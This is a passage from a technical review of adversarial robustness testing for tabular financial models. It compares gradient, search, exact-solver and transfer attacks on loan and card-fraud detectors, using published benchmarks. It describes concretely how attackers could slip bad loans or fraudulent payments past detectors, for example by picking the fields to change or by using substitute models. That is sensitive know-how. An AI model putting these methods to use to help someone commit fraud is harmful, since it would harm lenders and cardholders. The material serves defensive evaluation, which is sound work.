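MOEVA is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients, so it works on trees as well as networks. It keeps a population of 200 altered versions of a record. In each generation, it combines and mutates them to make 100 new ones, then keeps the best 200, judged by how well they fool the model, how close they are to the original and how nearly they obey the rules. Over 100 generations, it needs about 10,000 scores per record from the model. MOEVA is therefore a query attack, but not one that many loan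 applicants could carry out.

The third attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Any record on which MOEVA succeeds is a case that the gradient attack missed.

### What the search adds on ordinary networks

Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network for tabular data on Lending Club loans. They attacked only loans that went bad and that the network had flagged, because a dishonest borrower would want such a loan to go unflagged. They froze 19 fields that the lender controls, limited the total change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, and counted an invalid record as a failed attack. The table shows the percentage of bad loans that each network still flagged.

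| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both (CAA) | Missed by CAPGD, found by MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 1.9 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Out of 1,000 bad loans, TabTransformer flags 695. CAPGD, the gradient attack, gets 424 of these past the network, and the search gets another 192 past it. A bank that ran only the gradient attack would have found about two thirds of these 616 loans. On RLN and VIME, the gradient attack found nearly all such loans. The search alone would have been a poor test of VIME, since it left 24.1% of bad loans flagged and CAPGD left only 2.6%. Neither kind of attack is reliably stronger, and a tester can't tell in advance which one a network will resist.

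The details of a gradient attack can matter even more than the choice between gradients and search. CPGD, an earlier attack by the same group, lowered none of the five figures in the "No attack" column. A bank using it would have concluded that all five networks were fully robust, including RLN, which CAPGD defeats almost completely. The repair accounts for part of the difference between the two attacks, since TabNet flagged 30.4% of bad loans under CAPGD without it and 6.3% with it.

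Gradient attacks failed worst outside finance, on neural networks that detect traffic from hijacked computers. CAPGD did not succeed once against any of the five designs, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy on the same data from 96.1% to zero. RLN seemed to withstand MOEVA too, with 94.0% accuracy after 100 generations, but its accuracy fell to 24.1% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000.

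CAA doesn't always find the worst case on the loan data either. When the permitted distance rose from 1 to 5, the share of bad loans that STG still flagged under CAA rose from 38.5% to 48.9%, and TabTransformer's share rose from 2.2% to 7.1%, which is one of the warning signs described earlier. At distance 5, CAA must have missed successful attacks against STG on at least a tenth of all the bad loans.

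### Networks with adversarial training

The comparison matters more for a defended network, because a bank may rely on that defence. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version of the same project, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) ran the gradient attacks and the search separately on adversarially trained networks. The results for CPGD and CAPGD differ sharply from the later paper's, so the figures below shouldn't be compared with the table above. In the earlier version, CPGD also repairs records after each step, and it was the stronger of the two gradient attacks against all three defended loan networks.

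| Defended network | No attack | CPGD | MOEVA | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 74.5 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| RLN | 70.7 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| VIME | 65.4 | 25.3 | 22.6 | 14.7 |

Against RLN, CPGD got 15 of every 1,000 bad loans past the network, CAPGD got 6, and all three attacks together got 46. The two gradient attacks therefore found fewer than half of the 46, even if they never succeeded on the same loan. The difference between 15 and 46 is small in absolute terms, and a bank might accept either figure. The gap was much larger for a phishing detector built on the same design, which after adversarial training kept 81.1% accuracy under CPGD but only 56.3% under MOEVA.

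One plausible reason is that the networks trained on examples from a gradient attack, so they learned to resist the changes that gradients find, while the search looks for others. Although those examples ignored the rules for valid records, training on them gave TabTransformer and RLN a good deal of protection against attacks that follow the rules. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the adversarial examples that take the least compute to generate are good enough for training, but the result for VIME suggests that this depends on the network.

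*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the tests to more than 200 models. Under CAA, adversarial training raised the share of bad loans that TabTransformer flagged from 7.9% to 70.3%, and RLN's share from zero to 63.0%. VIME's share rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%. STG's share fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, because the training left it flagging only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack.

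Robust accuracy here counts only bad loans, so a model can score well by refusing more people. One TabNet in the benchmark scores 100% on Lending Club because it flags every loan. The next highest score, 81.2%, belongs to an STG network trained on attacked and synthetic records. Its precision and recall imply that it flags about 63% of all loans, compared with about 42% for an ordinary STG network. Some of its apparent robustness therefore comes from turning away borrowers who would have repaid.

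*TabularBench* also includes attacks that do not apply the rules, and these had no effect on the ordinary loan networks. TabTransformer flagged 69.5% of bad loans both before and after such an attack, because the altered records were invalid and counted as failed attacks. An attack with the rules built in reduced the figure to 7.9%.

### Solving a tree ensemble exactly

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, and gradient-based attacks are one way to use that knowledge. If the model is a tree ensemble, the attacker knows every threshold and the value at each leaf, and can use them to compute the smallest input change that alters the decision.

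Suppose a lender adds the outputs of three trees and declines anyone whose total is above zero. The first tree gives 0.5 if stated income is below 40,000 and −0.3 otherwise. The second gives 0.4 if the loan is above 10,000 and −0.2 otherwise. The third gives 0.3 if income is below 45,000 and the loan is above 8,000, and −0.4 otherwise. These thresholds divide possible applications into nine groups, and every application in a group has the same total.

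| Stated income | Loan up to 8,000 | Loan from 8,000 to 10,000 | Loan above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40,000 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 to 45,000 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 45,000 or more | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

An applicant with an income of 38,000 who asks for 12,000 scores 1.2, and the lender declines. They could get approval by asking for 4,000 less or by overstating their income by 7,000. But if we measure a change by the field that moves most, the smallest one that works is to overstate income by 2,000 and ask for 2,000 less, as the table shows. An applicant who needs the full 12,000 can use only the last column, and must overstate their income by at least 7,000.

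A real ensemble has hundreds of trees and far too many groups to list. Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 how to give the problem to an integer-programming solver, a program that finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under stated conditions. Let y be 1 for each leaf that the altered record reaches and 0 for every other leaf, and let v be the number at the leaf. For the lender above, the solver looks for the smallest change that satisfies

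Σ y = 1 within each tree, and Σ v·y ≤ 0 over all trees

A single record must also be able to reach all the chosen leaves. For example, no record can reach both a leaf that requires an income below 40,000 and one that requires at least 45,000. The solver rules out such combinations without trying them one by one.

If the solver finishes, it returns either the smallest successful change or a proof that no change within the budget works. No gradient attack on a neural network can guarantee either result. The tester can also add the rules for valid records as constraints. For example, the instalment is a fixed multiple of the loan amount once the interest rate and term are fixed, so the tester can run the solver once for each term the lender offers.

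Since the solver may not finish on a large ensemble, a bank could first try the fast bound from Hossain and colleagues and use the solver only for the refusals that the bound can't certify. XGBoost can therefore have a white-box test even when a benchmark leaves its gradient-attack entry blank.

### FraudBench's three protocols

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests how much the treatment of rules changes the result by running CAPGD on the same undefended networks under three protocols. In Protocol A, the attack ignores the rules. Protocol B uses the same attack but discards invalid records afterwards.

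Protocol C enforces the rules at each step of the attack and has two versions. C1 recalculates the instalment on Lending Club and restores categories on the other datasets, so that a card can't become partly Visa and partly Mastercard. C2 also freezes every field that the attacker could not change in practice.

The table gives the PR-AUC after each attack and, in brackets, the number of valid flips, averaged over three runs. A valid flip is a changed prediction on a record that still satisfies the rules. Sparkov is a set of simulated card payments, of which 0.6% are fraudulent.

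| Dataset | No attack | A: rules ignored | B: filtered afterwards | C1: rules built in | C2: rules and frozen fields built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

On Lending Club, with the same network and budget, filtering for the rules after the attack finds about four valid flips among roughly 26,800 test loans, while building the rules into the attack finds 2,832, or about 11% of the loans. A tester who only filters afterwards, as in Protocol B, might conclude that the network is safe, but that protocol measures only how often an attack run without the rules happens to produce a valid flip.

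The PR-AUC under Protocol B is misleading for the same reason. On IEEE-CIS, no attacked record was valid, so there should have been nothing to score. The reported 0.433 equals the score without an attack, which suggests that the benchmark put the original records back. In effect, Protocol B measures ordinary accuracy there, which also explains why it can reverse the ranking of models. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranks last in Protocol A (0.037) and first in Protocol B (0.548).

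Freezing fields raised the number of valid flips on Lending Club from 2,071.0 in C1 to 2,832.3 in C2, so the C1 attack missed valid attacks that were open to it and did not find the worst case. The best attacker with every option would succeed at least as often as one with fewer. Freezing fields did not make the attack better at fooling the network, because 73.2% of the flips in C1 were valid, which puts its total at about 2,830, almost the same as in C2. It probably kept the attack from breaking rules that the repair in C1 doesn't cover, such as the one about open and total accounts.

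Freezing fields had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where it cut valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3 and brought the PR-AUC almost back to its original level. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the loan model's heavy reliance on fields that a borrower can influence, whereas the payment model relies on fields that the platform controls. However, they describe their choice of changeable fields for IEEE-CIS as conservative, so the true number of valid flips could be well above 4.3.

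A test without the rules would have given the right PR-AUC for Lending Club, since A and C2 both end at 0.105, about the lowest possible score on this dataset. On IEEE-CIS, the same test would have greatly overstated the danger from an attacker with limited control. The flip count also has a weakness, because it combines errors in both directions. Some of the 2,832 flips may be good loans that the model classified as bad after the attack.

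### Gradients against queries

FraudBench also lets us compare an attacker who has gradients with one who sees only scores. On the undefended network, with a budget of 0.1 and no rules, the gradient attack CAPGD lowered the PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS to 0.075, and the score-only Square Attack lowered it to 0.109. On Lending Club, the figures were 0.105 and 0.121. On Sparkov, Square Attack did slightly more damage, lowering the PR-AUC to 0.003, compared with 0.005 for CAPGD. On the European card data, CAPGD lowered it to 0.598 and Square Attack to 0.651, but that difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

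On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, Square Attack did at least 90% of the damage that CAPGD did. Hiding the weights of these networks would have protected them very little from an attacker who could see scores and make enough queries. The benchmark doesn't test attacks with few queries, and it doesn't run Square Attack with the validity rules built in. Filtering out the invalid records raised the Lending Club score from 0.121 back to 0.305, so almost none of the damage came from valid records.

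The results of Simonetto and colleagues partly fill this gap, because MOEVA is a query attack that keeps records valid. On ordinary loan networks, it did more damage than CAPGD to TabTransformer and TabNet, much less to VIME, and about the same to the other two. An attacker who can only submit valid records and see scores can be as dangerous as one with gradients, if the lender answers 10,000 queries per application.

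### XGBoost on the card data

The most striking contrast in FraudBench is for XGBoost on the European card data, where PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Taken at face value, these results mean that an attack using only the model's decisions made the model nearly useless, even though it had held up against an attack using its scores.

The two results may not be comparable. Square Attack ran with a budget of 0.1, but Zeng and colleagues give no budget for HopSkipJump. Because HopSkipJump starts from a record that already fools the model, it can succeed on almost every record unless the tester limits how far the final record can be from the original. Without that limit, a fraudulent payment changed into a completely different payment would count as a success.

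The other HopSkipJump scores for XGBoost fit this explanation. An attack that moves every record to the decision boundary, however far away it is, would make the model's outputs nearly equal and its ranking close to random. XGBoost scored 0.060 on IEEE-CIS and 0.185 on Lending Club, where a random ranking would score about 0.035 and 0.2. On the card data, a random ranking would score about 0.002. This evidence is only circumstantial, since the Lending Club score comes from one run and the IEEE-CIS score from two.

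If HopSkipJump stayed within 0.1, then Square Attack missed nearly all of the model's weaknesses, and tests of tree ensembles that rely on Square Attack provide little evidence of robustness. A bank could check whether HopSkipJump's final distances stay within 0.1 on its own model. On the card data, an exact solver would also be practical because each test set contains so few frauds.

### Is adversarial training the best defence?

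Zeng and colleagues also compare defences for the neural network, using Protocol C2 for data with rules and Protocol A for the card data.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Input clipping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card data | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
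| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

They conclude that adversarial training is the strongest of these defences on the three datasets with rules. Input clipping was unlikely to do as well, because it changes only values more than three standard deviations from the mean. The attack moves each field by only 0.1, so clipping leaves most attacked values unchanged.

The evidence for adversarial training is weaker than it looks in the table, because the comparison uses only CAPGD, the attack that also generated the training examples. A network that had learned to resist CAPGD but was still vulnerable to other attacks would score just as well. The benchmark includes two query attacks that could reveal this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report results for either against the defended network.

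On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, the defended network also scores higher under attack than the undefended network does on unaltered records. Training on altered records can make a network more accurate on ordinary data, which could explain this. On IEEE-CIS, the difference is also smaller than the variation between runs. But in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, high scores under attack came from networks that had learned to recognise the attack. The comparison omits the defended network's score on unaltered records, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

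*TabularBench* provides better evidence for adversarial training, because it trained networks on ordinary PGD examples and then tested them with CAA, which includes a gradient-free search. TabTransformer and RLN kept most of their accuracy under CAA, but VIME did not, so a bank can't assume that adversarial training will work on its own network until it has also run a search attack.

Zeng and colleagues also tested an ensemble that averages a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. On IEEE-CIS, it scored 0.063 under unrestricted Square Attack and 0.030 under the restricted attack in Protocol C2. The unrestricted attacker could have made the same changes as the restricted one, so unrestricted Square Attack fell well short of the worst case here.

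### From payments to engineered features

All the attacks so far change the model's inputs directly, but a card thief can't directly edit the aggregated features described earlier. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) start from what the thief does and work out how the model's inputs change as a result. Their study, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, comes from the fraud-detection company Feedzai.

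Suppose a payment of 100 is part of the 1,200 spent on a card in the last hour. If the thief lowers the payment to 50, the total falls to 1,150 and the payment's share of it falls from 8.3% to 4.3%. Attack propagation updates all three numbers together. An attack on the model's inputs could halve the payment but leave the total at 1,200, which is as contradictory as a loan with the wrong instalment.

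A rule that checks a single record can catch some of these contradictions, but not all. Melo and colleagues give the example of an attack that raises the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12. Nothing in the record looks wrong, but to make the new count true, the thief would have to move several other payments into those 24 hours, which would change the features of those payments too.

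Some feature updates are too slow to calculate exactly during an attack, especially when the thief delays a payment. For features with many payments behind them, such as a large shop's monthly total, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value at the new time. For features with few payments, they trained a separate model to predict the new value. They removed the features that these models predicted badly, which did not noticeably reduce the detector's accuracy.

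They also replaced the perturbation budget with a cost for each action, which they set after interviewing fraud experts. The total cost ranges from 0 to 100.

| What the thief changes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| Card number only | 33 |
| Card number and all other card details | 49 |

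Melo and colleagues used searches that need only a model's scores to attack a boosted-tree fraud detector trained on online card payments from a real payment network. The detector used features from a production system and caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine payments. Even random search, with 500 attempts per payment, succeeded on 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the cost limit. Changing the card was especially effective. The best method was a greedy search, which tries a range of values for every field and then makes the single change that lowers the fraud score most.

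Adversarial training with these attacks prevented a loss of about 30% in ranking quality under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original detector did no better than guessing. The training also lowered ranking quality on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. As in FraudBench, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so protection against other attacks could be weaker.

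Simonetto and colleagues defend altering the model's inputs directly. They cite earlier research on text, malware and botnet traffic, which found that such attacks can stand in for real ones with much less effort, as long as the altered records obey the rules. This finding may hold for loan applications, where most of the rules concern a single record, but it is less plausible for card fraud, where the features link many payments.

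A test that changes only the model's inputs can also miss the thief's best attack. When a thief switches to a new card, the number of payments in the last day might fall from 12 to 1, and dozens of other features reset too. A perturbation budget of 0.1 standard deviations excludes nearly all of these changes. Even an exact solver would miss the attack under this budget. It could prove that no change of up to 0.1 standard deviations gets a fraudulent payment approved, but the thief could still get the payment through with a second stolen card.

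## How well do attacks cross from a substitute model to a financial target?

An attacker who can't run attacks on the bank's own model can train a substitute and attack that instead. The attack carries over to the bank's model only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, which depends on what the attacker knew when building the substitute. That knowledge can range from the bank's own training data, with only the model missing, to some records from elsewhere and a rough idea of which fields matter.

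### Same data, different model

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report a transfer rate of 94% on card fraud. They trained a logistic regression on the 2013 European card data, attacked it with FGSM, and passed the altered frauds to a random forest trained on the same dataset. The forest misclassified 34 of the 36 altered frauds.

Those 36 had already fooled the logistic regression. The test set contains about 98 frauds, so the attack succeeded on about 35% of them. FGSM also changed every field by 2.2. In Fok and colleagues' printed example, this barely affected the amount (19.73 became 17.53), but it also shifted 28 principal components that a thief cannot set, many of which were originally smaller than 1. They don't report how a direct attack on the forest would have done.

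The attack on the logistic regression was also flawed. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56% at a budget of 2.2, then stayed at 56% for larger budgets. But the model's score is linear, so a large enough step along the gradient must make it classify every fraud as legitimate. FGSM probably left some records unchanged because the gradient is zero when the model is very confident, as described earlier. In that case, the 36 successes were the frauds that the logistic regression was least sure about, and the forest may have been unsure about them too.

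Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They attacked nine models on Lending Club loans with CAA, the gradient attack followed by a search, then tested the loans altered to fool each model on the other eight. The nine were the five neural networks from the previous section, XGBoost, a random forest, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These last two are already trained on large numbers of synthetic tables, so instead of training them, the user supplies labelled examples (up to 10,000 in this study) along with the record to classify.

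The table shows the percentage of bad loans that each model still flagged.

| Target | No attack | Direct attack | Best substitute | Worst substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 7.6 (VIME) | 58.0 (STG) |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 5.5 (RLN) | 58.9 (STG) |
| VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 7.9 (RLN) | 56.4 (STG) |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 14.1 (RLN, VIME) | 59.4 (STG) |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 (VIME) | 52.1 (STG) |
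| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 (VIME) | 52.2 (STG) |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 (VIME) | 58.5 (STG) |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 (VIME) | 55.4 (STG) |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 (TabTransformer) | 65.1 (TabNet) |

Attacks built on VIME as the substitute did as much damage to XGBoost as direct attacks, and far more damage to the random forest. A white-box attacker could also have used VIME, so the forest's 27.5% under direct attack was not its worst case. The gradient half of CAA can't run on trees, so the direct attack relied on search alone, which evidently missed many successful attacks.

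The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on the substitute. XGBoost still flagged between 10.2% and 58.5% of bad loans across the eight substitutes, with a median of about 31%. STG was the worst substitute for every other model, probably because CAA rarely fools STG and so produces few altered loans to try on the others. Tree models were poor substitutes even for other tree models. Attacks built on XGBoost left the random forest flagging 39.2% of bad loans, perhaps because the search only has to cross XGBoost's thresholds and the forest's thresholds are at different values.

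An outsider doesn't know in advance that VIME will work best, but one with the loan data could train their own XGBoost model as a mock target, try several substitutes on it, and keep the best one.

An attacker needs much less data and training to use the foundation models as substitutes. With 10,000 loans and no training, attacks built on TabPFNv2 reduced the share of bad loans that XGBoost flagged from 67.9% to 32.7%. Attacks built on VIME did much more damage, but VIME was trained on a dataset of over a million loans.

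Lending Club may be an unusually easy case for transferring attacks. In a test on phishing web addresses, XGBoost still flagged 46.6% of them after an attack built on the best substitute model, compared with 16.3% after a direct attack.

### Less data, or different data

In the 2023 version of their project, Simonetto and colleagues limited the attacker's data. They attacked each loan network through substitute models of two other designs, trained on the target's full training set, a tenth of it, or separate loans from the same dataset. The table again shows the percentage of bad loans flagged, averaged over the two substitutes. "Defended" means adversarially trained.

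| Target | No attack | Direct attack | Full training set | A tenth of it | Separate loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 30.9 | 23.1 |
| TabTransformer | 70.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| VIME | 66.6 | 6.6 | 28.2 | 36.6 | 28.9 |
| RLN, defended | 70.7 | 66.1 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| TabTransformer, defended | 74.5 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| VIME, defended | 65.4 | 14.7 | 38.1 | 45.5 | 40.0 |

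Against all three undefended networks, an attacker who had separate loans and none of the training loans did between 63% and 89% of the damage of a direct attack, and more than an attacker who had a tenth of the training set. Sharing records with the target therefore seems to matter little here, and having enough records may matter more. These figures are averages, and individual results varied widely. When the attacker had a tenth of the training set, VIME flagged between 20.5% and 52.6% of bad loans, depending on the substitute and the run.

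Data overlap matters more for foundation models. Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 through copies of the model, varying the examples each copy was given. When the copy had the target's own 10,000 examples, which made it identical to the target, TabPFNv2 flagged 9.2% of bad loans under attack. It flagged 32.6% when the copy had a different 10,000 examples from the same source, and 46.0% when the copy had only a tenth of the target's examples. The corresponding figures for TabICL were 10.1%, 27.9% and 43.4%. The paper's text describes the different examples as more effective than the exact ones for attacks on loans, but its figures show the opposite. A plausible reason for the sensitivity to overlap is that these models get all their information about a lender from the supplied examples, so a new sample moves the decision boundary more than it would in a network trained on hundreds of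 thousands of loans.

Simonetto and colleagues intended the test with separate loans to cover, among other cases, an attacker who uses one bank's public data against another bank. The test makes that attack easier than it would be in practice, because both sets of loans were drawn at random from one lender and had the same fields, years and kind of borrower. A second bank would differ in all three, so 63% to 89% is probably too high for an attack across banks.

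They also repeated every attack without the rules for valid records, and transfer almost completely failed. RLN, for example, still flagged at least 67.3% of bad loans on average, compared with 68.1% without an attack. They conclude that an attacker must know the rules. That may be true of someone who edits the model's inputs, but a borrower only fills in a form. If the borrower asks for a smaller loan, the lender calculates the instalment, so the record is consistent even if the borrower doesn't know the formula.

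### Defended loan models

Adversarial training nearly stopped transfer attacks on two of the three networks. Out of 1,000 bad loans, a direct attack got 46 past the defended RLN, while a transfer attack built from separate loans got 4 past it. Against the defended TabTransformer, the direct attack got 37 through and the transfer attack got 6. The defence was much weaker on the third network, VIME, where the transfer attack got 254 through.

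These results are encouraging, but the attackers used undefended substitutes, and in *RobustBlack* that choice understated the danger to defended image models. Until someone tests defended substitutes on loan data, the 46 is a safer planning figure than the 4 for the defended RLN.

### Data from compromised accounts

Fraudsters who attack bank accounts can also collect data through malware that records a customer's payments on the customer's computer. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) summarises an attack of this kind by Carminati and colleagues on bank fraud detectors. The attacker had old transactions and could make payments from the victim's account. They trained their own detector on the old transactions and used it to choose the amounts and times of the fraudulent payments. On two private datasets of real bank transactions, between 60% and 100% of these payments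 evaded the target detector.

Doytshman and colleagues ran an experiment on purchases from a real e-commerce platform. The attacker had the histories of 320 to 1,921 customers, and the platform's detector was trained on other customers. The attacker knew the detector's features and general type of algorithm, but not its training data or parameters.

The substitute was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence of ten purchases and tries to rebuild it. A sequence that it rebuilds badly counts as suspicious. The target was one of two older methods that flag records lying far from normal ones. To disguise a fraudulent purchase, the attack works in four steps:

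1. Insert the purchase into the victim's real history and collect every ten-purchase sequence that contains it.
2. Compute the gradient of the autoencoder's error for each sequence.
3. Adjust the purchase in each sequence to reduce that error, changing only its amount, category and time.
4. Average the adjusted versions into a single purchase.

Someone who controls the account could choose all three of those fields, which makes this attack more realistic than most of the others in this section. Doytshman and colleagues report that 92% to 98% of the disguised purchases went undetected.

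However, that range may not be a transfer rate. The paper defines the measure by whether the substitute detects the purchase, but elsewhere describes it as based on the platform's own detector. The researchers also inserted all the frauds themselves, so the result doesn't show how the detector would classify real thieves' purchases.

Fraud detectors protect some customers better than others, presumably because a strange purchase stands out less in an irregular history. Doytshman and colleagues trained a model to predict how exposed each account was, and attacked the 100 most exposed. Compared with attacking accounts at random, this raised the success rate of disguised purchases by 19%. For purchases with randomly chosen details, it raised the success rate by 58% and the money stolen by 166%. A thief with no attack algorithm can therefore gain a good deal from knowing which accounts are most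 exposed, and a gradient test on individual records does not measure this advantage.

### Transfer compared with queries

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) ran transfer and query attacks on the same four tree ensembles. Their three datasets cover hateful Twitter accounts, deaths in intensive care and video quality. None is financial, but the comparison is still useful because tree ensembles are the kind of model banks seem to use most.

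The attacker trained a neural network on one part of the training data, and the target was trained on another part of the same size. The researchers duplicated records of the rarer class before dividing the data, so copies of some records would have ended up in both parts.

The table shows success rates against XGBoost. The boundary attack is the older random-walk method that HopSkipJump refined. In the last two columns, one transfer attacker randomly picked which fields to change, and the other trained a tree model to find the important ones.

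| Dataset | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer, random fields | Transfer, important fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 100% | 100% | 12.1% | 36.3% to 70.9% |
| Intensive care | 99.9% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 36.1% to 48.9% |
| Video quality | 81.7% | 67.9% | 50.1% | 49.5% to 50.2% |

Query attacks succeeded more often than transfer attacks, but they needed many more queries. HopSkipJump used over 100,000 queries per record against XGBoost on all three datasets. The boundary attack used about 275 on the Twitter data, 911 on the intensive care data and 58,861 on the video quality data. A transfer attack used one query, to submit the finished record.

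The attack's 50% success rate on video quality probably arose because it flipped nearly every record of one class and almost none of the other. Half of the attacked records came from each class, and the success rate was close to 50% for every target and every way of choosing fields. A fraudster needs errors in only one direction, so such an attack would succeed almost always or almost never, depending on which class it flipped.

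Itzhakev and colleagues also tested which attacks are easier to detect. They compared each successful adversarial record with genuine records of the class the model assigned to it, using an isolation forest, which flags records that can be separated from the rest in few random splits. It detected every boundary-attack record on the Twitter data and 95% to 97% on the intensive-care data. For transferred records with well-chosen fields, it detected at most 20% on the Twitter data and 30% on the intensive-care data. Part of the reason is that query attacks changed about 103 fields on the Twitter data, while transfer attacks changed only about 7.

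An input check of this kind could therefore stop some successful query attacks, but it would let most of the transferred records through. It might also raise too many false alarms for card payments. Its false alarm rate was below 5%, but a 5% rate on 100,000 payments would mean 5,000 false alarms, compared with 300 for the working detector in the earlier example.

### Payment histories and prices

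Some financial models take a sequence as input instead of a single row. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that classify customers from their list of card transactions. The attacker didn't know the target model and could only add transactions to the end of the list, which a customer can do by making purchases. Adding a couple of well-chosen transactions was enough to make a network misclassify a customer.

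*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum et al., 2020) studied attacks whose size is limited to keep the attacker's costs down. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya et al., 2021) computed one fixed disturbance in advance and added it to later market data. It fooled three trading algorithms, including in tests where the attacker did not have the target model. The attacker does not need to see future prices to use a fixed disturbance, but still has to create it in a real market by placing orders, and other traders may react to those orders.

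### Where partial knowledge comes from

In the experiments by Itzhakev and colleagues, knowing which fields mattered raised the attack success rate against XGBoost on the Twitter data from 12% to as much as 71%. In consumer lending, some of this knowledge is public. FICO, the company behind a widely used US credit score, publishes the approximate weight of each group of factors, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. US lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons. One applicant's reasons reveal little, but a group of applicants who compared theirs could work out which fields cause most refusals.

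Counterfactual explanations give an attacker more information, because they describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as asking for 9,000 instead of 12,000. If the suggested change is the smallest one that works, the altered application lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. For a linear score with four fields, the boundary has four unknowns once we ignore the overall scale, so four independent explanations are enough to calculate it. An attacker would need far more for a tree ensemble, but each explanation still provides a point that would otherwise take many queries to find. Withholding these explanations would also hurt honest applicants, who benefit from them.

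Attackers can train a substitute model on data from public sources such as Lending Club, or on stolen account histories. Doytshman and colleagues note that attackers usually lack large amounts of financial data unless they use a banking Trojan, malware that steals customers' login details.

People can use what they learn about a model without building a substitute. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a large field experiment in Kenya, where people had a financial reason to change how they used their phones so that an algorithm would classify them favourably. The experiment compared ordinary machine-learning rules with rules that allowed for how hard each behaviour is to change. The second kind, designed to hold up even when people know the rule completely, did better. Unlike adversarial training on small perturbations, this defence relies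 less on behaviour that people can easily fake, whatever the size of the change.

### Does a white-box score predict transfer?

A bank could use its white-box results to rank models by their resistance to transfer attacks. The nine Lending Club models in Djilani and colleagues' study allow a rough check of how well this works. The models' rankings under direct attack and under transfer from the best substitute have a rank correlation of 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Much of the disagreement comes from the random forest, which ranks second under direct attack and second from last under transfer.

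A fairer white-box score for each model is its lowest result across all the attacks, since a white-box attacker could run them all. Using this score raises the correlation to about 0.7, partly because the white-box and black-box scores become identical for three models. Neither correlation is precise, because they come from only nine models and one dataset.

The size of the transfer risk is harder to predict than the order. In the 2023 results of Simonetto and colleagues, the defended VIME and the undefended TabTransformer were about equally weak under direct attack, flagging 14.7% and 13.5% of bad loans. When the attacks were transferred from a substitute trained on separate loans, VIME flagged 40.0% and TabTransformer only 20.0%. The gap between direct and transfer attacks on VIME was wider on their botnet data, where a direct attack cut its accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8% but no transfer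 attack reduced it at all, even when the substitute was trained on the full training set.

Good white-box results were more reliable than bad ones. STG and the defended RLN and TabTransformer all held up well under a direct attack that combined gradients with search, and even better under transfer. The random forest shows why a middling result from search alone should not be trusted. A bank that uses tree ensembles should therefore include attacks from several neural network substitutes in its white-box test, which takes little extra work because the bank already has the data.

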